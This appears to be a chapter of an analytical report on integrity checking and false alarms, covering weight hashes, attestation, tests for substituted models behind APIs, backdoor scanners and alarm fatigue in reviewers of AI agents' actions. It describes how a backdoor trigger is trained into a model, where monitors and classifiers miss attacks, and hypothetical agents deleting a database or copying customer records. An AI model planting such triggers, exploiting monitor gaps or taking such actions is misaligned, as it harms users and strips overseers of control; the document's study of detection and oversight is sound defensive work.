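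A hash check on a model's weight file almost never misses a change to the file, and almost all its false alarms come from routine administrative changes. If an engineer saves the same weights in another file format, the bytes change and so does the hash, even though the weights are identical. The operator can avoid this by hashing the weights themselves in a fixed order and encoding. That won't help if the engineer also quantizes the weights, rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the weights, so only a record of the decision can show that somebody approved it.

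Stale reference values can produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs a model on 200 servers, releases a new version twice a month and checks every server hourly, but updates its list of approved hashes an hour late. It gets 200 false alarms per release, or 4,800 a year. If an intruder alters one server every ten years, there are 48,000 false alarms for each real one. But all 200 servers report the same new hash after a release, so the company can treat them as one alarm and investigate 24 a year. An intruder's version would have a different hash and still stand out.

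*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes the same problem with integrity checkers for operating systems and proposes a remedy based on digital signatures. The publisher signs the hash of each new file with a secret key, and the checker accepts any file with a valid signature, even if its hash isn't on the list yet. The paper claims that this eliminates the risk of false positives. That may be true of updates with a valid signature, but an administrator's own script or an emergency repair may not have one. A signature also shows only that someone with the key approved the file, so the checker will accept malicious code that an attacker inserts before the publisher signs it.

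Logs need a different arrangement because they grow all the time. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $e_t$ is the new entry and $\|$ means concatenation. If somebody alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every hash from $h_{500}$ to $h_{10000}$ changes. An intruder who controls the whole file can recompute these hashes, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone can't show because the shortened version is still valid. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected.

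A chain can break without tampering. A program may crash halfway through writing an entry, or two programs may write at once. A company might delete a customer's personal data because the law requires it, and if the company planned badly, the deletion breaks every later link. Even an intact chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

Remote attestation extends these checks to a machine that someone else controls. It relies on a trusted platform module, a chip that holds running hashes and signs them with a key that ordinary software can't read. Whenever the machine loads a file that the policy covers, the operating system adds the file's hash to a log and the chip folds the same hash into its running total, as in a hash-chained log. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) explains how Keylime, an open-source attestation system, uses the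 chip:

1. The verifier, a program on a separate machine, sends a random number and a list of the running hashes it wants.
2. The chip signs those hashes together with the random number, and the machine returns them with its logs.
3. The verifier checks the signature. The random number proves that the reply is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
4. The verifier tests the logs against the signed hashes, which exposes any entry that somebody has altered.
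5. It compares the logged files with its policy and judges the machine trustworthy or untrustworthy.

The last step relies on what *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) calls golden values, the known good states that an administrator has recorded, and these become outdated. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The same experimenters found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection, so Keylime could miss attacks as well as raise false alarms. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes another test, in which researchers ran a script that was missing from the approved list, and Keylime could detect such violations in under a second. It would have reacted the same way to a maintenance script that a colleague forgot to list.

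Operators can also use attestation to prove which AI model they are running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small language model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code it runs. With 64 simultaneous requests, the environment reduced the model's throughput by less than 3%. A customer could then compare the attested hash of the weights with one from the developer. But the provider has to offer attestation, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

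### Checking a model through its interface

Most customers can't use attestation to check which model they're getting, because they only send text to a provider's interface and get text back. A dishonest provider could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

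An obvious way to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises is to run that model on a trusted computer, turn off random word choice on both sides and see whether the answers are identical. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions on two open models and several commercial services, and the answers never matched exactly. Unless every service was cheating, this test would falsely flag nearly every honest provider.

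The answers differ because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

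A model's answers can vary even on one system. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one large Qwen model, asked the same question 1,000 times without random word choice, gave 80 different answers. The choice of program used to run a model can also change what it writes, according to *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of five such programs with the rest of the setup held fixed.

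Researchers therefore compare distributions of answers instead of single answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential early version. The customer collects several answers to each question from the service and several from a trusted copy, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between the two sources is:

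$$D = A_{\text{copy}} + A_{\text{service}} - 2A_{\text{across}}$$

$A_{\text{copy}}$ is the average number of matching positions between two answers from the trusted copy, $A_{\text{service}}$ is the same average for two answers from the service, and $A_{\text{across}}$ is the average when one answer comes from each. If these averages are 20, 20 and 17, the distance is 6. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero.

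The customer can check whether a distance of 6 is surprisingly large by mixing all the answers, splitting them at random into two new groups and recomputing the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is about 5%. In simulations with 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the median miss rate for quantized or watermarked models was 22.6%.

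Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. They used a stricter false-alarm limit of 1% and failed a service only if at least half of ten repeated tests raised an alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the failures. But the failures show only that those services behaved differently from Meta's weights run at two standard levels of precision. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the sample answers suggested that its text was just less varied, which a different setting for random word choice could cause without any change of model.

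The 5% and 1% limits hold for a provider that runs the model exactly as the tester does, which real providers rarely do. Cai and colleagues note that even reputable services can be far from the reference on this measure. They also found that the test misses partial substitution. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized version of the model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest provider.

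Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies tried to deal with both problems. Their test uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer from the service is. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all answers together, so the test adjusts for the overall level of randomness in the batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A substitute model should produce a few of these while the provider's other answers look normal.

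To set the threshold, the researchers ran the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. For each setting, they found the number of too-surprising answers that an honest batch of 200 exceeds at most 5% of the time, and used the highest of these numbers. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than seven answers in 200 are too surprising. They tried the test on 26 services they considered honest and on artificial mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from another model.

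| Advertised model and type of request | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest service | Miss rate for main substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.8-27B, short answers** | 3.5% | 67% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use** | 0.2% | 31% |
| **Gemma-4-31B, short answers** | 0.3% | 11% |
| **Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use** | 6.9% | about 0% |

The main substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was its previous release, which is hard to tell apart from it. When the researchers took that release from the developer's platform, the test missed it in nearly every batch of ordinary requests, but it caught models from other families almost every time.

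These false-alarm rates depend heavily on which settings the researchers included when calibrating the test. The developer of Qwen applies a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When the researchers left such penalties out of the calibration, the test raised a false alarm in 26.9% of audits of the developer's own service. Another provider adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary requests. The answers had in fact changed, but the provider openly documents the added instructions.

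The sample of services is also small. None of the 26 had a false-alarm rate above the researchers' limit of 10%, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to 11% of all honest services could exceed it. And the researchers judged honesty from each provider's documentation and a short test of its settings, so they couldn't be certain what any service was running.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for a substituted model by asking the service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases. With 80 requests, the test had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a miss rate of 15% when 30% of the answers came from a substitute. The miss rate excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models they tried, because those pairs were too alike for the test to separate reliably.

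At those rates, precision would be 34% if one service in a hundred cheats and 93% if one in five does. Cheating may be that common among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues report that about 45.8% of the services in the study that found the fake GPT-5 failed a fingerprint test. That figure counts flagged services, so it probably includes some false alarms, but even if far fewer services cheat, this is a more favourable setting than a search for one harmful action in 10,000.

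Their live test shows how easily such an alarm can mislead. They compared pairs of providers that offered the same open model, and the test could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level code that runs on the chips. A customer who had paid for full precision might consider the quantized version a breach of contract, while one who only wanted the right model would consider the alarm false.

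Providers can make these checks far more exact by cooperating. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the customer agree on a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The provider's software adds the resulting random amounts to the scores of the possible next tokens and picks the token with the highest total. The customer repeats the calculation on a trusted copy of the model and records how far the provider's token falls below the copy's own first choice. The gap is zero if both chose the same token, and the test averages the gaps over many tokens. When both parties are honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

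With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the researchers could detect quantization to four bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The researchers calibrated the test on honest runs that used different chips and divided the work in different ways. For one of the three models, honest runs with software from Hugging Face differed from the reference about as much as runs in which the researchers had deliberately reduced the precision of the model's working memory. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main results and argued that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. A provider that honestly used that software might therefore set off false alarms much more than 1% of the time. Including those runs would protect that provider, but would also make the deliberate reduction much harder to detect.

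Customers can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires no trusted copy of the model. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities that a service reports for the first token of an answer, and can detect a single step of further training. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe a method that needs only the text of the answers in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). It uses questions for which the model's top choices for the next token are tied, because even a slight change to the model can break the tie. They report that it costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

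Greater sensitivity doesn't help explain the changes a detector finds, though. The tracking study monitored hundreds of services and found dozens of changes that nobody could explain. Some may have been secret substitutions, and others routine upgrades. The study sensibly recommends using such an alarm to start a closer investigation.

### Scanners for hidden backdoors

None of these comparisons helps if the approved model was already harmful. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. Somebody trains a small model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" (the trigger) before the question and train the model to agree with the user's wrong answer (the payload). If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model normally answers Lima,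 but it accepts Quito when the question begins with the trigger. The model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem. If a company approves this model and stores its hash, the model will still match that hash in later checks.

A backdoor scanner examines a model without needing an approved version for comparison. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, makes the model write text without giving it a question, which may lead it to repeat a trigger it memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and according to the paper, the scanner can't certify a large frontier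 model.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none of 13, and the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. A company that scanned 1,000 downloaded models, one of which had a backdoor, could expect about 50 false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate and 200 at 20%. Each might take an expert days to resolve, because proving that a model has no backdoor is very hard. The miss rate is also uncertain, since five misses in 41 give a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%.

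The method may also depend on the trigger being a short, fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a subject such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without being given a question, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete program, but it suggests that the scanner would struggle to find such a trigger.

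Other detectors look for prompts that trigger a backdoor while the model is in use. Their false-alarm rates are per prompt, so they can't be compared directly with a scanner's rate, which is per model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set a detector's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on 50 harmless prompts, then tested it on 50 others with models that had no backdoor. It reports that false alarms stayed low. But even if there were none in 50 prompts, the true rate could be almost 6%. At a rate of 5%, a million prompts to a model with no backdoor would produce 50,000 false alarms.

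Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a low acceptance rate as a warning of tampering, because a backdoor trigger that makes the large model behave strangely should also make it reject more of the draft. But acceptance is also low for some harmless requests, especially those with short answers, so a threshold chosen for long reports could raise many false alarms on a service that mostly gives one-line replies. The detector will also miss a backdoor that the small model has learned too, because the two models will agree.

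A scanner may also find a trigger that the developer added on purpose. Some developers train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret phrase so that they can later prove a copy is theirs. The scanner would correctly detect a hidden response, but the response is authorised and harmless.

### Seals and sensors on hardware

An intruder who can touch a server might read secret keys from its memory, attach a device to its wiring or take the chips away. The simplest protection is a seal, such as a numbered tag or a sticker that tears when somebody opens the case, which an inspector checks on a later visit. A torn seal shows that the case has probably been opened, but a technician could have torn it while replacing a fan, or a cleaner could have caught it with a cable. The inspector can check the maintenance records, and if they explain the damage, resolving the false alarm takes perhaps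 an hour and a new sticker.

A sensor can respond to tampering at once. One common design surrounds the protected parts with a mesh of fine wires and monitors the current through it. Cutting or drilling through the mesh interrupts the current, and the device erases its keys before the intruder can read them. Banks use similar devices to guard the keys behind card payments. Other sensors react to light inside a closed case, unusual temperatures or changes in voltage. All of these conditions can have harmless causes, such as a hot lorry, a failing battery or a power fault.

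The response affects the cost of a false alarm far more than the sensor does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 AI chips, that intruders attack one chip in 100,000 each year, and that a successful attack costs $10 million. The sensors catch 90% of attacks and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip per year, so the company gets about ten false alarms a year. The cost formula used earlier for thresholds gives these results if each response would prevent the loss:

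| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of ten | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect the seal later** | $100 | $1,000 | 1 |
| **Erase the keys and restore the machine** | $5,000 | $50,000 | 50 |
| **Disable the chip permanently** | $40,000 | $400,000 | 400 |

An alarm from these sensors has a likelihood ratio of 900, so even permanently disabling the chip would be worthwhile, although fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 90, which would still justify erasing the keys but not disabling the chip.

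The assumption that every response prevents the loss overstates the seal's value. An intruder may have copied the keys weeks before an inspector finds the seal torn. The company can still replace the keys and look for the culprit, but it can't undo the theft. This is the main argument for an automatic response, and it is strongest when the stolen information can't be replaced or made safe again.

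The table's figures also apply only if false alarms happen one at a time. If the cooling fails and 1,000 sensors react to the heat, erasing the keys costs $5 million in one night, and disabling the chips costs $40 million, four times as much as the attack the company feared. An enemy who only wants to stop the company's work could cause this by heating or shaking the racks. And if the erased keys were the only way to decrypt the company's records or model weights, a single false alarm could make them permanently unreadable.

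Less drastic responses avoid some of this. Keylime can revoke the keys that a server uses for network and disk encryption, which cuts the server off from the rest of the system. If the company keeps copies of the keys elsewhere, it can reissue them after an investigation, but it has to protect the copies too. The company could also let one sensor suspend a machine but require a different kind of sensor to confirm the alarm before any keys are erased. That helps only if the sensors don't react to the same harmless causes, and dropping a server may set off all of them. The company can switch the sensors off during planned maintenance, but then an intruder who knows the schedule, or a malicious technician, can open the case without setting off an alarm.

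## Alarm fatigue and the evidence for it

The calculations so far have assumed that whoever receives the alarms investigates the last one of the day as carefully as the first. Alarm fatigue, a decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action, would make that assumption false. People may respond more slowly or less carefully, or stop opening the alarms at all. To demonstrate alarm fatigue, a study has to show both that the response declined and that the earlier alarms were the reason, and very few studies do.

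### Fatigue and four things that resemble it

Alarm fatigue occurs when false alarms wear down a reviewer's habit of investigating each alarm. Suppose a company's reviewer can investigate 200 alarms a day. In her first week, she reads the transcript behind every alarm and stops an agent that was about to delete a customer database. Sixty working days and 12,000 false alarms later, she receives an identical alarm and closes it after a glance, even though she has time to read the transcript.

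On another day, the reviewer receives 500 alarms, and the real one is number 431. She never gets to it, although she would have recognised it. Her problem is overload. It could have happened on her first morning, and two more reviewers would solve it.

Rational discounting means ignoring a source of alarms because nearly all of its past alarms were false. For example, if a rule has raised 1,000 alarms about a company's backup program, all of them false, a reviewer closes that rule's alarms unread and spends the time on other alarms. If an engineer fixes the rule and tells her, she starts reading its alarms again the next day, whereas a fatigued reviewer might keep closing them.

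The low-prevalence effect can occur without alarms. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, even if they look at every item. Psychologists have found this in laboratory versions of baggage screening. If the reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and only one contains a theft, she may miss it. She would be more likely to notice it if 100 of the others also contained thefts.

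Complacency is misplaced trust in a detector that stays silent. Suppose a reviewer opens a transcript to answer a billing question, and the transcript shows an agent copying customer records to an outside address. She doesn't look closely because she assumes the detector would have raised an alarm. She trusts the detector because it has been right before, so false alarms didn't cause her mistake.

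Researchers often merge these problems. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue, the usual name in computer security, by three quantities. They are the share of alarms on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alarms that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy $Q$ since the start of a shift:

$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

On this definition, fatigue occurs when any of the three exceeds what the site can tolerate. The reviewer with 500 alarms would count as fatigued because she left 300 unopened, however carefully she investigated the rest. Only the drop in accuracy measures a decline, and it would also appear if analysts were sleepy at the end of a night shift.

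A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, distinguished fatigue from not relying on alerts. The participant said the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved there". A survey that counted ignored alarms would probably still have reported fatigue at that hospital.

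### Students and unreliable alarms

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published *Cry Wolf*, a book on false alarms, and researchers still call the loss of response that false alarms cause the "cry-wolf effect". They have since looked for it in public warnings of tornadoes and bushfires. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has a high false-alarm ratio, warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. The false-alarm ratio is weather forecasters' term for the share of warnings that come to nothing, which is one minus precision.

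*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured the effect in a laboratory. Bliss gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported that about 90% of students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none. The urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on how students responded.

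Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. When 25% of alarms are true, a student who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 25% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The students may have been unwilling to ignore every alarm, or may have hoped to guess which ones were true.

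Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies and deciding which containers of product to send back for reworking. An alarm system marked each container as good or bad, with a false-alarm rate of 40% and a miss rate of 20%. The researchers kept these rates fixed but varied the share of bad containers across five groups of students, which gave alarm precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

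In the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group acted on only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups acted on almost all of them. Individual students' strategies varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten and another 16 responded to some but not others. The remaining three, including one whose alarms were 90% false, responded to almost every alarm.

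Ignoring the alarms paid better at low precision. Students gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, and their bonus depended on the total. At 30% precision, a student who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for one who acted on a random 30% of alarms and 30% for one who acted on all of them. The low-precision groups also completed more of the arithmetic.

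The students' behaviour looks much more like rational discounting than fatigue. Before the main task, they had practised with feedback and then seen a table of how often the system was right, so they knew how far to trust an alarm. The number of alarms can't explain the result. The error rates imply that the 10% group received about 42 alarms per 100 containers and the 90% group about 73, so the students who ignored the most alarms received the fewest. The students also couldn't have overlooked anything, because they had no way to inspect a container.

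The experiment gives limited support to Axelsson's assumption that a security officer stops taking alarms seriously once half or more are false. The response rate jumped between 50% and 70% precision, but 50% was the break-even point in this game because players lost two points for either kind of error. In an earlier study that Manzey and colleagues describe, people responded quickly at precisions of 39% and above and slowed down only at 25%. The precision at which people stop taking alarms seriously probably depends on the task, and someone who would lose 1,000 points for a miss should respond at a far lower precision.

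A security officer can also investigate an alarm, which these students couldn't. When Manzey and colleagues let other students check alarms against further data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but giving the students another task did affect the result. People seem willing to check alarms that are probably false if they have the means and aren't too busy. Axelsson's standard therefore seems too strict for a well-staffed team, though perhaps not for an officer with other duties.

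The students trusted the system's silence more than its alarms. In the three groups where silence was most often correct, every student let at least 90% of the unflagged containers pass, even though about one in seven unflagged containers in the 50% group was bad. Letting them pass wasn't complacency in the sense above, because the students had no way to check. Many students began to rework unflagged containers only where most of those containers were bad.

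### Hospital monitors and computer reminders

Patient monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate leaves its set range, which can happen when the patient rolls over. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier hospital research in which 74% to 99% of monitor alarms needed no action. If "harmful" means needing action, the alarms' precision was 1% to 26%, roughly the range in which many of the students stopped responding.

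*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alarms from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. In some of these studies, staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. In others, hospitals switched alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience with alarms had exhausted the nurses. These findings are good evidence that the alarms are a burden, but weaker evidence that staff become less responsive to them, because an observer who sees a nurse ignore an alarm can't tell whether she is fatigued, overloaded or correctly discounting a loose sensor.

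Comparisons between staff who receive many alerts and staff who receive few have a similar problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts a shift reported larger losses of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. According to the review, such a study can't establish the cause. Nurses who get more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time for each.

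Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the explanations for alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The computer system had shown these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

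The researchers tested two hypotheses. The first was cognitive overload, in which clinicians accept fewer reminders when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative reminders. The second was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond well to a new reminder at first and then gradually stop responding to it. Desensitisation is closer to alarm fatigue as defined here.

| Difference in exposure or workload | Acceptance of reminders |
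|---|---|
| **One more reminder per visit** | 30% lower |
| **Share of repeated reminders higher by five percentage points** | 10% lower |
| **More patients or visits a year** | No clear difference |
| **More months since a new reminder appeared** | No consistent decline |

A reminder counted as repeated if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues used repetition as a proxy for being uninformative because they couldn't judge more than a million reminders by hand, so the study contains no false-alarm rate. Clinicians can also have good reasons to decline a repeat, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in June. If a clinician had declined a reminder once, the chance of declining a later repeat was 88%, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted it the first time.

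The 30% difference could arise because clinicians have limited time. A clinician who acts on one reminder per visit accepts 33% of them when there are three and 25% when there are four, a drop of a quarter without any loss of attention. Clinicians who receive more reminders may also have more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarms of every kind add to the same fatigue. The researchers suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients explained this result.

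The evidence against desensitisation is also limited. Only six new reminders had enough data to analyse. Response peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, which was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Clinicians were already receiving thousands of other reminders a year, so any fatigue could have set in long before these six appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

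Later writers have overstated how conclusive this research is. Misro and colleagues, for example, cite it for the claim that false alarms slow clinicians' responses to genuine events, but the research did not measure response times or determine which events were genuine.

A lower override rate after a hospital removes alerts does not necessarily mean that staff are paying more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose pharmacists overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they had always overridden. If they responded to the remaining 500 as before, they would override 430 of them, or 86%. To show that attention improved, researchers would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

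### What security analysts report

Most of the direct evidence about fatigue among security analysts comes from interviews and small surveys. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven security centres, five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not.

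The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* is one lead analyst's estimate, not a count. The analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false and that the team still had to look at them. Survey respondents gave other figures, including one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated and 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. The researchers concluded that the 99% were mostly benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. One interviewee had a customer that sold drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

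Reviewers may react differently to different false alarms. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lost respect for alarms from products that didn't explain why an alarm had fired. Some of these products gave only a one-sentence description. An alarm can therefore lose an analyst's trust by being hard to check as well as by being wrong. Analysts who monitored networks for paying clients also described pressure to act on alarms they doubted, and they forwarded these to be safe.

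Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people in other security centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the study found that these people didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The two groups may disagree partly because they define false positives differently. An analyst who calls the drop-table alarm correct but irrelevant might report few false positives, while a colleague who counts such alarms as false might report 99% from the same queue. Neither study used a random sample. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, mostly at security companies, and warn that their results may not apply to other industries or regions.

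Perceptions can't establish how many real attacks analysts overlook, or whether they overlook more as false alarms accumulate. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers took a more direct approach by showing operators various alarms and recording what they decided and why. A single test like this can measure operators' accuracy, but not fatigue, which is a decline in accuracy. For evidence of that decline, Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioners' reports and the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues. A centre could measure it by giving analysts alarms with known causes at different times in a shift.

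### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest of these tests of attention concerns AI agents. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would default to auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's commands. In the older manual mode, users get a permission prompt for each action that their settings don't already allow. These prompts work like alarms with a very low threshold, since nearly all are for harmless actions.

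The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command did not run even if they did. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier.

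| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. With this many testers, the 95% interval for the human figure is about 12% to 16%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The testers would also have added little as a second check, because they approved 110 of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

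Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. We would expect this pattern from alarm fatigue. The study is unusual because it measured failures to notice danger instead of asking people how tired they felt.

But the decline explains little of the testers' poor performance. If all of them had done as well as the early group, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Whatever caused most of the failures was present near the start. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, which would be fatigue from before the study. Others may not have understood the commands, or may have seen little reason to protect a test environment that wasn't theirs.

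The decline also comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. A tester could see the command after 50 prompts only if the session lasted that long, and people who approve prompts quickly may get through more of them. Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 5%, however many prompts they have seen. If 60% of the early group were careful and everyone in the late group was hasty, the block rate would fall from 17% to 5% even though nobody's attention had changed.

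That example is extreme. For any two types of tester with fixed habits, the share of careful ones would have to be at least 3.4 times lower in the late group (17 divided by 5) to explain the whole difference. Selection on that scale is possible but seems unlikely, so some of the decline is probably real. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose the moment for the dangerous command, both of which would help settle the question.

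If attention did fall, repeated prompts are only one possible reason. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had also worked longer and had learned that prompts in this study were usually harmless. They could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, but ignoring it was harder to justify, because by the rule of three, 50 harmless prompts in a row are still compatible with a danger rate of up to 6%.

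The comparison with the classifier leaves out false alarms, so a tester or program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate in employees' ordinary work suggests that the classifier didn't get its score by blocking indiscriminately, but that rate comes from different commands. The choice of clearly dangerous commands may also have favoured the classifier. When Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions, and nobody has tested people on the same requests.

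Anthropic sells the classifier, ran the comparison, and published the result in an announcement promoting the classifier's use, which is a reason to want an independent replication with the full data. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that correcting for ordinary bias probably would not reverse it for commands as plainly dangerous as these. It is much less certain how far the result applies to developers protecting their own work, because they have more to lose and know which files matter.

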